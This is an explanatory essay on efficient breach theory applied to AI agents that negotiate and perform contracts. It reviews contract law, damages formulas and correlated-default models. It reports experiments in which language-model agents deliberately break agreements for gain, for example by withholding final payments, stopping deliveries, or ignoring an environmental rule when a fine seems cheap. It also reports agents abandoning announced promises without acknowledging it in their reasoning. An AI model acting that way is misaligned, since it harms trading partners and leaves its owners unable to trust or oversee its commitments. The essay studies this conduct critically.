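# When many AI agents breach contracts at once: substitute markets, damages and the limits of efficient breach

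## Breach, substitute purchases and damages

The theory of efficient breach, from the economic analysis of law, holds that a party may break a contract when performing would cost more than performance is worth to everyone concerned, as long as that party pays for the other side's loss. The theory deals with one contract at a time, and it works most easily when the disappointed party can buy the same thing from someone else. If hundreds of AI agents that reason in much the same way break their contracts in the same week because the same price has jumped, their customers may not find substitutes, damages may not make up the loss, and breaches that each look sensible may together do more harm than good. No such episode among AI agents seems to be on record, so assessing these risks means relying on contract theory, experiments, case law and past shocks in which people and firms stopped performing.

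An AI agent that makes and performs contracts is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that a person or firm has authorised to find trading partners, agree terms, place orders and pay. When conditions change, it may also decide whether to carry out or abandon a deal, within any limits its owner has set. The owner is responsible for the result.

### Where the theory came from

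The idea of efficient breach is usually traced to Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money or going to jail. For such a person, the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that "you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Holmes set aside the few cases of specific performance, in which a court orders a party to do what it promised on pain of prison. *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* dates his view back to an article of 1872.

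Holmes was describing how the law operates, and said plainly that nobody should mistake the description for cynicism. Later writers turned it into advice. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, points out that Holmes attributed the perform-or-pay view to the bad man, while the theory of efficient breach attributes it to the law. Some scholars, including Perillo (2000) in *Misreading Oliver Wendell Holmes on Efficient Breach and Tortious Interference*, think the later literature gets Holmes wrong.

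The modern theory starts with Birmingham's *Breach of Contract, Damage Measures, and Economic Efficiency* (1970), which argued that the law should encourage a party to breach if it can still profit after leaving the other side as well off as performance would have. Richard Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* made the idea famous two years later, and Charles Goetz and Robert Scott named it "efficient breach" in 1977.

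### When breach pays

Klass illustrates the mechanism with an example. In January a seller agrees to deliver 100 units by July at $10 each. Each unit costs the seller $8 to make and ship. The buyer will spend $6 a unit turning the goods into a product that sells for $18, so a unit is worth $12 to the buyer, and each side expects to gain $2 on it. In April a competitor of the buyer offers the seller $13 a unit, which it can afford because its production method is cheaper. The seller cannot make more than 100 units, so it has to choose between the two buyers.

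If the seller breaks the contract, it owes expectation damages, meaning money that puts the victim where performance would have put it. Here that is the buyer's lost profit of $2 a unit. The seller's choice then depends on the size of the rival bid:

| Rival bid | Profit from performing | Profit from the rival sale | Damages owed | Profit left after breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $2 | $3 | $2 | $1 |
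| $12 | $2 | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| $13 | $2 | $5 | $2 | $3 |

Breach pays the seller only if the rival bid is above $12, which is what the goods are worth to the original buyer. The two figures match because of how expectation damages are set. If *p* is the contract price, *c* the seller's cost, *b* the rival bid, *v* the value to the buyer and *D* the damages, then performing earns the seller *p* − *c* and breaching earns *b* − *c* − *D*. Breach therefore pays whenever *b* is greater than *p* + *D*. Expectation damages set *D* equal to *v* − *p*, so the contract price drops out and breach pays only when *b* is greater than *v*, meaning that someone else will pay more for the goods than they are worth to the buyer. At a bid of $13, breach is also the better outcome overall, since the goods create $7 of value per unit in the competitor's factory and only $4 in the buyer's.

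The same threshold applies when the seller's costs rise. If a factory fire pushes the cost up to $11 a unit, the seller loses $1 a unit by performing and $2 by breaching, so it performs. If the cost rises to $13, performing loses $3 a unit, so the seller breaches and pays damages. The threshold is higher when the buyer has already spent money preparing. If a breach would waste $2 a unit of that spending, the buyer's loss is $4 a unit, and a rival has to offer more than $14.

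In 1936, Lon Fuller and William Perdue asked why courts award expectation damages. It is easy to see why a seller should return a deposit or reimburse what the buyer spent in reliance on the promise, but expectation damages also give the buyer a profit it never had. Economists found an answer in the theory of efficient breach, because a seller facing lower damages would ignore part of the buyer's loss when deciding whether to breach. If the buyer has spent nothing yet and the law protects only spending, *D* is zero, and an offer of $11 is enough to make the seller breach even though the goods are worth $12 to the original buyer.

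Because breach pays when *b* exceeds *p* + *D*, even a small shortfall in the damages a seller expects to pay can spoil the result. If a court awards $1 instead of $2, the threshold drops to $11. It also drops to $11 if the court awards the full $2 but the seller expects only an even chance of having to pay.

### Cover and the two formulas

Klass's buyer has no way of getting replacement goods. Most buyers of ordinary commodities do, and lawyers call the replacement purchase "cover", a term that has nothing to do with insurance. In the United States the main rules stand in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose part on sales nearly every state has enacted. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-712* allows a buyer to cover by making, in good faith and without unreasonable delay, any reasonable purchase of substitute goods. The buyer can then recover:

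*cost of cover − contract price*

A buyer who does not cover keeps its other remedies. The chief one is in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-713*, which measures damages by the market instead of by an actual purchase:

*market price when the buyer learned of the breach − contract price*

Both sections add incidental losses, such as the expense of arranging a replacement, and consequential losses, such as profits lost while a production line is idle. They also subtract any expenses the buyer saved because of the breach.

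Suppose the buyer in Klass's example can get the same goods at a spot price, the price for prompt delivery, of $11. It buys there and collects $1 a unit from the seller, so it pays the agreed $10 net and keeps its $2 profit. The seller owes half as much as before, and breach is now profitable at any bid above $11. That is the right threshold, because replacing the unit costs $11. Damages can also be calculated from the invoice for the substitute, so nobody has to find out what the buyer's factory costs to run or what its product would have sold for.

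The theory of efficient breach requires damages to equal the buyer's loss, but it does not strictly require cover. In Klass's example, the buyer has no substitute, and the theory still gives the right answer because the seller pays the whole of the lost profit. Cover keeps the loss small and makes it easy to measure.

*Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co* (7th Circuit, 1986) shows the same thing from the seller's side. An Indiana electricity company had signed a long-term contract for a fixed quantity of coal from a Wyoming mine, at a price that could rise but not fall below a floor. Fuel costs dropped, buying electricity became cheaper than generating it from this coal, and the company stopped taking deliveries. Nobody else wanted the coal, so the mine had no substitute customer and depended on damages alone to make up its loss. Posner, by then a federal appeals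 judge, upheld damages of $181 million, the contract price less the cost of mining over the life of the contract. The court nevertheless called the breach efficient, since the coal cost more to dig than it was worth, and refused to order the company to go on buying.

The mine's owners also pointed to the miners who had lost their jobs and the local businesses that had closed. The court held those losses irrelevant because the miners and businesses were not parties to the contract. Damages for breach cover only the other party's losses. This limit matters little for one contract but much more if many breaches together damage a whole market.

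The opinion also states that a fixed-price contract exists to allocate the risk of price changes. The seller bears the risk that the market rises, and the buyer bears the risk that it falls. Klass says the same of forward contracts between traders in a busy market, and concludes that a contract which only shifts risk cannot be efficiently breached. The formula for market-price damages supports this conclusion. If the spot price in the example jumps to $15, a seller who abandons the $10 contract to sell at spot takes in $5 more but owes the buyer $5 in damages, because the buyer could have resold the goods for $15. A seller who expects to pay damages in full therefore has no reason to breach just because the market price has jumped. If sellers do abandon contracts in large numbers to sell at a higher spot price, they probably expect to pay less than the formula requires, to pay late, or not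 to pay at all.

The case for letting agents breach and pay damages depends on three conditions: the victim can get a substitute, the award equals the loss, and the breacher pays. A single breach by a solvent seller in a busy market will usually come close to meeting all three, because the buyer's replacement order is too small to move the spot price, that price is a fair measure of the loss, and the seller has the money. Each condition becomes doubtful when many sellers breach together. The conditions are also linked, because a shortage of substitutes raises the market price that sets the damages, and so raises the amount each breacher must pay. In a severe enough shortage, there may be no market price from which to calculate damages, and courts then need other rules.

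### Why few economists defend the simple theory

Klass reports that hardly any economically minded scholar would now defend the theory in this simple form. Part of the trouble is the cost of litigation. Lawsuits and settlements use up money that the breach was supposed to save, and they put some victims off suing altogether. Those who do sue must prove their loss, under rules that limit what they can recover, and so tend to get too little. The theory also asks the seller to know things that sellers seldom know. To choose correctly in the example, the seller must know the buyer's expected profit and how much the buyer has already spent. (A liquid spot market eases this problem considerably, which is a further reason why cover matters in practice even if theory can do without it.)

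Even if the law gave the buyer specific performance, the seller could offer to pay the buyer for a release. On 100 units, the buyer stands to make $200 from delivery and would want at least $201 for a release, while the seller would pay up to $299. If they settle on $250, each is $50 better off than under performance. The goods go to the competitor, as they would under expectation damages, but the gain is divided differently. The court in the coal case reasoned similarly. It expected that an order to keep buying would have ended in a negotiated cancellation, and saw no reason to give the mine that bargaining leverage.

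Bargaining also has costs. Each side can get a release only from the other, and neither knows the other's limit, so they may haggle for a long time or fail to agree. Which remedy costs less is an empirical question, and Klass finds very limited data on it.

Expectation damages can also make buyers careless. In a variation on the example, the buyer can spend $200 early on equipment and save $40 if the goods arrive. With a 20 percent chance of breach, the early purchase loses $8 on average (0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $200). A buyer with a right to full damages will still buy early, because the seller covers the $200 after a breach.

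The theory of efficient breach still has some use. Klass keeps a revised version, in which the parties themselves want efficient remedies because the remedy affects the price. The first question in this version is who should choose the remedy. But the simple version is a poor guide to what a person or software should do with a contract that has become a bad deal.

### Whether payment makes the breach acceptable

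Many contract theorists object on other grounds. They hold that a promise to deliver contains no implied option to pay instead, so someone who breaks it does wrong even if they pay damages promptly. On this view, damages may discharge a further duty that the wrong creates, much as an apology might, but they do not cancel the wrong, and the law should not encourage it. The division of the gains also looks bad, because efficient breach gives the extra dollar to the seller who broke the promise, when the buyer might have earned it by taking delivery and reselling to the competitor at $13.

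Klass credits Richard Craswell with a fairly good answer to the complaint about the dollar, which is that the buyer has already been paid for it through a lower price. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a rival offer that would yield an average gain of $200. A seller who may breach and pay damages keeps all of that gain, so the chance is worth $20 to it in advance. Under specific performance, if the seller and buyer split the gain evenly, the seller would expect only $10. It will therefore charge about $10 less for the order if the buyer accepts damages instead. This assumes that the parties are informed and that the price adjusts.

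A different reply to the deeper objection, that a wrong remains a wrong, is that sophisticated commercial parties in fact mean "perform or pay", as Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz argue. A passage quoted in *the never ending saga of contract law* (2016) calls such an agreement a dual performance contract, under which the promisor must either trade the goods or pay the other party what it would have gained from the trade. Someone who pays that sum has kept the contract, so there is no breach. Posner, in a later essay building on Holmes, likewise treats a contract as an option to perform or pay.

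How far the dual performance view applies depends on what the parties meant, and Klass and the philosopher Seana Shiffrin have both published criticisms of it. It is more plausible for two trading firms than for a household that has ordered a new kitchen. It also makes payment part of the promise, so a seller whose agent cancels a delivery, and who then cannot or will not pay the damages, has broken a dual performance contract just as it would have broken an ordinary one.

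## Whether AI agents break contracts when it pays

The theory of efficient breach assumes that a party compares the cost of performing a contract with the cost of breaching it and chooses the cheaper option. In 2026 several research groups tested whether AI agents behave this way, mostly in simulated trading. The agents often broke agreements when doing so raised their payoff. However, hardly any of the experiments made the breaching party pay for the victim's loss, so a profitable breach was not necessarily an efficient one.

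### A supply contract over eleven weeks

The most direct test is ContractSim, a simulation that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In its main version, two language-model agents play a customer and a caterer. They negotiate a contract in plain English for up to 50 rounds, then perform it over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and in even weeks the caterer buys ingredients, cooks, and delivers pizza, pasta and soup. The customer's payoff is its remaining money plus the value it puts on the food, and the caterer's is its profit.

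The caterer's costs are uncertain. In the most volatile version, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 a unit with equal probability, and the other ingredients vary in the same way. The caterer pays for everything it orders but may receive only half of it, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient may spoil before the next round. The customer sees only what arrives. Once the contract is in force, the two sides cannot talk, renegotiate or ask for a refund.

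The three models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, although about 15 percent of the contracts did not benefit both sides. Unless prompted, the agents never included a clause for things going wrong, such as a right to carry a shortfall over to the next delivery, so their contracts gave no guidance on what to do when costs rose.

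To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts of varying difficulty and gave each to a fresh agent. The agent's partner was a computer program following one of three strategies. A "rational complier" earns as much as it can while keeping a 95 percent chance of fulfilling the contract. A "rational exploiter" takes what the other side gives but never does its own part, whether that is paying as the customer or cooking as the caterer. A "conditional complier" keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops. Every model played both roles against every program, and the programs also played each other, for a total of 4,860 games.

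### How often the agents breached

The conditional complier is the most informative partner, because it cooperates but does not let itself be cheated twice. Against it, the agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games:

| Role | Player | Breached first (% of games) | Deliberate (% of classified breaches) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 89.6 | $347 |
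| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4 | 96.3 | $356 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0 | 94.9 | $366 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0.0 | – | $344 |
| Supplier | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 89.3 | $54 |
| Supplier | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1 | 27.6 | $41 |
| Supplier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9 | 50.0 | $55 |
| Supplier | Conditional complier | 2.8 | – | $49 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until it had all the food and then withheld the last payment. By the last week the caterer has no food left to withhold, so the customer loses nothing by not paying. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the contract in 83 percent of its turns, or about five payments out of six.

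Suppliers had more to consider. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the price of its ingredients. It then deliberately stopped because it judged that losing the payment would cost less than performing. Holmes's bad man would make the same comparison, but he would also have to consider damages.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and records and classified each first breach as deliberate, a planning failure or a misreading of the terms. The shares are approximate because it made only one pass and left out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer, which lacked usable reasoning. Nearly all the customers' breaches were deliberate. Suppliers' breaches were more mixed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash mostly meant to deliver but ran short of ingredients or cash. The rate of deliberate breach is the better measure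 of whether agents breach when it pays. If the deliberate shares in the table hold for all first breaches, Claude Opus 5 breached deliberately as a supplier in about 37 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 14 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 4 percent.

The agents breached about as often on the hardest contracts, which a careful supplier had a 55 percent chance of fulfilling, as on the easiest, where the chance was 95 percent, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. Clauses that forgave a shortfall or allowed substitute dishes did little to reduce them. The description of the job may matter more. Sajja and colleagues reran the volatile version with the sums scaled up and the catering relabelled as hotel cleaning or AI hosting, but kept the underlying problem identical. Across both roles and all partners, Claude Opus 5 breached first in 32 percent of the catering games, 44 percent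 of the cleaning games and 57 percent of the hosting games.

Adding either of two instructions to the prompt sharply cut the rate of first breach, to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. One was to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that the agent would not be forced to break it. The other was a warning that a violation might lead to the loss of future contracts with the same partner. Each agent still played a single game, so the threat of losing future business existed only in the prompt.

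Keeping the contract cost money, though. With both instructions in place, the customers' payoffs fell towards that of the conditional complier, and the suppliers' fell well below it. Without the instructions, the models' advantage over the program came from breach. Excluding their gains from the weeks when they breached, all three earned less than the program in both roles. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason not to add such an instruction, and Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives.

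### Breach for gain and efficient breach

Damages in ContractSim were zero (*D* = 0 in the notation of the previous section), so a party that breached lost only what the other side would still have paid or delivered. Under those conditions, breach can be profitable without creating any value, as when the customer withholds the last payment and keeps money owed to the caterer.

A supplier's breach can destroy value. In the volatile version with low valuations, a pizza is worth $12 to the customer, and its ingredients cost $6 at average prices, or about $8 allowing for lost deliveries. A caterer who refuses to make it because the remaining payments come to less than $8 destroys about $4 of value. A portion of soup is worth $3 and costs about $3.30, also allowing for lost deliveries, so refusing to make it could be efficient if the caterer made up the customer's loss. But the customer's valuations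 are private, and a caterer with no damages to pay would treat both dishes alike.

The experiment also differs from a commercial market. It involved only two parties, so the victim could not buy a substitute elsewhere and the supplier had no rival buyer to tempt it. There was no court, and the prompts did not mention one. The prompts told the agents to maximise profit or utility, which may account for some of the breaches. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

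*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the last two points, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In its game, a seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, which raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, it will accept even a very low offer from the buyer, so a seller who expects this does not adapt the product. This is called the hold-up problem. A contract can solve it by letting the buyer purchase at $15,000 or not at all. In theory, the contract no longer protects the seller if the buyer can let that option lapse and then name its own price.

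People do not quite follow the theory. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 67 percent of sellers invested under the weaker, renegotiable option, compared with 41.5 percent without a contract. The AI sellers followed the theory exactly, adapting in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games with the renegotiable option, a reference price or no contract. They also stopped adapting under the strict option when the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would purchase even the unadapted product, so they were not just responding to the presence of a contract.

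Yao and colleagues then removed the instruction to maximise profit, and investment did not change in any of the three regimes they retested. The instruction may explain less of the behaviour in ContractSim than it seems to. This evidence is indirect, because a buyer who lets an option lapse breaks no contract, but it suggests that terms that work between people partly because of a sense of fairness may give no protection between agents.

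### Promises that nothing enforces

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests promise-keeping with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. On 60 of the 80 boards, at least one player needs the other's chips to reach the goal. Reaching it earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5 more. The players can promise to supply the chips for some of each other's later moves, but a player can decline when the move comes.

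The six models, each playing against a copy of itself, failed to honour 32 percent of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 1 percent, GPT-4.1 on 23 percent and Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, on 94 percent. These rates are not directly comparable with the ContractSim rates because they count individual promises rather than whole games. They also include cases where a player had run out of chips, and the models are older than those in ContractSim. The rates still differ enough between models to show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

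The agents could also negotiate a contract before the game began. In one form, a program carried out the agreed transfers automatically, and a player who could not supply a promised chip scored zero. Joint scores rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract. In another form, the contract was left in ordinary language, and a separate model decided at each move whether it applied. Both players then reached the goal only 46 percent of the time. These contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but the agents proposed half as many further trades, often saying the contract made them unnecessary.

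A contract that executes itself removes the opportunity to breach, so it prevents efficient breaches as well as harmful ones. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that such precise contracts may do worse in volatile conditions, where nobody can foresee every outcome. A sudden jump in prices would be one example.

Agents may also abandon a commitment without remarking on it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, placed nine models in simple one-shot games after a public announcement of what each would do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, and for most models the reasoning usually did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. This is limited evidence about contracts, because the researchers had assigned the announcements, the rules described them as non-binding, and no one had given anything in return. Still, an owner who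 searches an agent's reasoning for signs of breach could miss many breaches.

### Penalties, liability and reputation

Damages ought to make agents more careful, if the agents take them into account. Well before language models, *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) applied efficient breach to software agents that depend on each other's work. It recommended fixing the penalty in advance, because an agent cannot work out when to keep its commitments unless it knows what a breach will cost.

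Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a fixed penalty of this kind in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, produced and bartered three goods over 200 rounds. In one arrangement, they could sign contracts that made a party in breach pay its victim 6 points. An agent gained 3 points from each unit of a good it needed, so the penalty equaled the loss from two undelivered units, exceeded the loss from one, and fell short of the loss from three or more. A fixed sum like this discourages small breaches too much and large ones too little, whereas expectation damages rise with the loss.

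Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including these contracts, a public reputation score and plain communication, adding saboteurs to the market in stages to test how well each arrangement held up. The best was mediation, which let agents hand a trade to a neutral program that carried it out on terms they had voted for. The comparison did not include a price shock, so it does not show how well penalties would hold when breach suddenly becomes more profitable for everyone.

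Stating a penalty can also reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for an office purchase. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, but only 34 percent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemma 4 31B, also from Google, dropped from 100 to 48 percent. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100 percent.

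This resembles the perform-or-pay view of contract, with the fine treated as a price. The expected fine was well below the $2,400 that the company would save, so an agent that compared the two would break the rule. But some models did not calculate well. In another version, the prompt called the rule optional but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, which made the uncertified suppliers the more expensive choice. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in only 18 percent of those trials. Efficient breach theory assumes that the breaching party responds to the size of the expected payment, and this model often did not.

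Okamoto and colleagues studied a public regulation, and the fine would not have gone to an injured trading partner. An agent might treat a debt to a customer differently. No comparable experiment seems to have varied the damages a court would award and measured how often agents breach in response.

Some evidence on liability comes from markets where sellers know more than buyers, as with many medical or legal services. Economists call these services credence goods because the buyer often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they got the right service. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with four sellers and four buyers all running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each buyer had either a large or a small problem, with equal probability. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost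 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who had to pay whether or not the treatment worked.

In single encounters with no rules, sellers with no stated goal and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Buyers stayed away, and the market collapsed. When the rules obliged sellers to solve the problem, every buyer took part. Sellers still overcharged, but that only shifted money from buyers to sellers. A rule that makes failure impossible is closer to specific performance than to damages, because the seller cannot leave the problem unsolved and pay instead.

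Erlei and Meub also let the same agents meet for 16 rounds. Prices fell and buyers returned, but the cheating continued. Some markets let buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, with inconsistent effects. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, buyers earned a total of $55 if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not. When sellers were given no goal, buyers earned $184 if they could recognise sellers and $103 if they could not. Buyers would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market.

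The likely reason is that buyers focused on price and did little to punish sellers who had cheated them. In human experiments with the same design, reputation helped more reliably. In ContractSim, by contrast, a sentence about future contracts was enough to cut breach sharply. An agent may respond to the prospect of losing business when its prompt mentions it, but breach doesn't actually lose it business in a market where the other agents keep coming back.

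### How much authority companies give their agents

These experiments matter commercially only if companies let agents commit them to contracts. There is little public first-hand evidence of whether they do, and no company appears to have published 2026 figures on how many binding purchases its agents make without human approval or how often the agents cancel them.

Researchers expect negotiation by AI agents to spread in procurement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. Once the firm has authorised the agent, the agent's offers and acceptances settle the terms, and the agent repeats any systematic error across many transactions.

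Other designs leave the language model much less discretion. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for negotiating freight rates in which fixed rules determine every numerical decision and the language model, if there is one, only writes the messages. Breach rates from ContractSim would be a poor guide to such a system, because the company would have written the rule for when to walk away. A company might also let an agent place routine orders but require a manager's approval to abandon one. A price shock would then produce a queue of requests to breach, and managers would decide how many to approve.

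## Why agents built on the same model may breach together

The breach rates in the previous section come from agents tested one at a time, so they do not show how many of a buyer's 40 suppliers will breach in the same month. If each supplier has a 5 percent chance of breaching in a given month, the buyer loses an average of two suppliers a month, whether or not the breaches are related. If the breaches are unrelated, the buyer almost never loses ten suppliers in one month. If all 40 suppliers decide alike, the buyer loses all of them in one month out of 20 and none in the other 19.

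### Where the correlation comes from

Sellers can breach at the same time for three reasons. A shock may raise all their costs at once, as when the price of fuel jumps. They may rely on the same data, such as a price forecast they all subscribe to. Or they may share a decision rule, so that they reach the same answer when given the same facts.

Human sellers have always faced cost shocks together, and a haulage firm pays the same for diesel whether a person or a program chooses its loads. Human sellers also share some data and ways of thinking, since firms in one trade read the same press and hire the same advisers. AI would add most to this existing correlation where people used to differ, for example in how they interpret the news or how much they dislike breaking a promise. In the hold-up game described earlier, human sellers split over whether to invest under the renegotiable contract,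 while the AI sellers all made the same choice.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the sources in a similar way for AI traders. They set aside each trader's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and divide the remaining behaviour into a part common to agents of one model family, a part common to all agents in the same surroundings, and a part peculiar to each agent. If *m*, *e* and *i* are the variances of these parts, the correlation between two agents is:

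*same model family: (m + e) / (m + e + i)*

*different families: e / (m + e + i)*

Switching to a different model removes *m* from the top of the fraction but leaves *e*. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, *e* came mainly from the agents' finances. They all started with the same cash and holdings, so they hit their limits at about the same time. Suppliers with similar credit lines would do the same.

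### The point at which breach pays

Suppose 100 sellers have each agreed to deliver goods in July at $10 a unit. A liability cap in each contract limits damages to $3 a unit. If the buyers' losses will reach the cap, a seller loses less by breaching than by performing once its cost of performing rises above $13 a unit.

In April each seller makes its own forecast of its July costs, and the estimates spread evenly from $2 below the average to $2 above it. If the average is $12, then 25 sellers expect costs above $13 and breach. Fifty breach if the average is $13, 75 if it is $14, and all of them if it is $15. Sellers breach one after another as the outlook worsens, which gives buyers some time to react.

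If all 100 sellers instead use the same forecast and the same rule, none of them breach at $12.90 and all of them breach at $13.10. The same 20-cent increase would have led only five more of the independent sellers to breach.

Sharing a forecast can also prevent breaches. If costs will be $12, the 25 independent sellers who breach are making a mistake, because they would lose $2 a unit by performing and $3 by breaching. An accurate shared forecast would have prevented those breaches. But if the shared forecast is $1.50 too high, all 100 sellers make the same mistake.

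In the example, AI makes no difference once the average estimate reaches $15, because the independent sellers have all breached too. A severe enough shock leads all sellers to breach despite their differences. Identical agents change the outcome of moderate shocks, when some people would have breached and others would have performed.

### How correlation changes the worst case

Banks have a standard way to calculate how many borrowers may default together, and it carries over to breach. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumes that a borrower defaults when its assets fall below its debts. For a contract, let each seller have a score *X* that measures how much better off it is performing than breaching. The score follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and has two parts:

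*X = √ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Z*

*Y* is a factor common to all sellers, which here combines the cost shock, the shared data and the shared decision rule. *Z* covers everything peculiar to one seller, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two sellers' scores. A seller breaches when *X* falls below a cut-off, set so that each seller has an overall probability *p* of breaching. For any given *Y*, the sellers' remaining differences are independent, so in a very large group the share that breaches settles at:

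*share breaching = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1 − ρ)]*

*N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a certain point, and *N⁻¹* is its inverse. For *p* = 5 percent, *N⁻¹(p)* is −1.645. Only one event in a hundred has a *Y* below −2.326. Putting in both figures with *ρ* = 0.5 makes the top of the fraction zero, and *N(0)* is 50 percent. Other correlations give these results:

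| Correlation (*ρ*) | Share breaching in a median event | Share breaching in the worst one event in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | almost 0% | 96% |

The average share is 5 percent in every row, but higher correlation makes the typical event milder and the rare one far worse. A buyer who judged suppliers on a few ordinary years would therefore think the most correlated group was the most reliable. When *ρ* is above 0.5, the most likely outcomes are that almost nobody breaches or almost everybody does.

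The formula also gives a rough idea of how much AI could increase simultaneous breach. Suppose, using invented proportions, that one tenth of the variation in sellers' scores comes from shared costs and news, four tenths from judgement, and five tenths from each seller's own costs and contract terms. If the sellers are people who judge independently, *ρ* is 0.1, and 17 percent of sellers breach in the worst event in a hundred. If agents running one model replace them, judgement is shared too, so *ρ* rises to 0.5 and 50 percent breach. Nobody seems to have measured the actual correlation among AI agents that perform real contracts.

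Such a measurement would have to be interpreted carefully, because Vasicek's *ρ* is the correlation between sellers' hidden scores, not between their breaches. With a 5 percent breach rate, a *ρ* of 0.5 produces a correlation of only about 0.2 between one seller's breaches and another's. Even so, when one seller breaches, the chance that any other seller does so rises from 5 percent to about 24 percent. Because *ρ* describes hidden scores, the correlations between models' errors reported below cannot be used directly as *ρ* in the formula.

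The formula also assumes very many sellers, none of them dominant. For smaller groups, Vasicek replaces *ρ* with *ρ* + *δ*(1 − *ρ*), where *δ* is the sum of the squared market shares. With ten equal sellers, *δ* is 0.1, so a correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.19 and the worst-case share rises from 17 to about 24 percent.

Bank regulators based their capital rules on a model of this type. The Basel Committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) that risks specific to single borrowers tend to cancel out across many small loans, so that only the risks that affect many borrowers still matter. A buyer that spreads its orders over many suppliers relies on the same effect, which is weaker if the suppliers' agents make similar decisions.

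### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Concern about identical decision-makers predates language-model agents. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than the alternatives for each user individually. The harm arises because users make the same errors. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where planting a single crop variety gives high yields until a disease arrives that the whole crop is vulnerable to.

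Sellers could use models from different companies, but different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another, run by HuggingFace. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. On Helm, the two wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random.

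Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors coincided, even if the models came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

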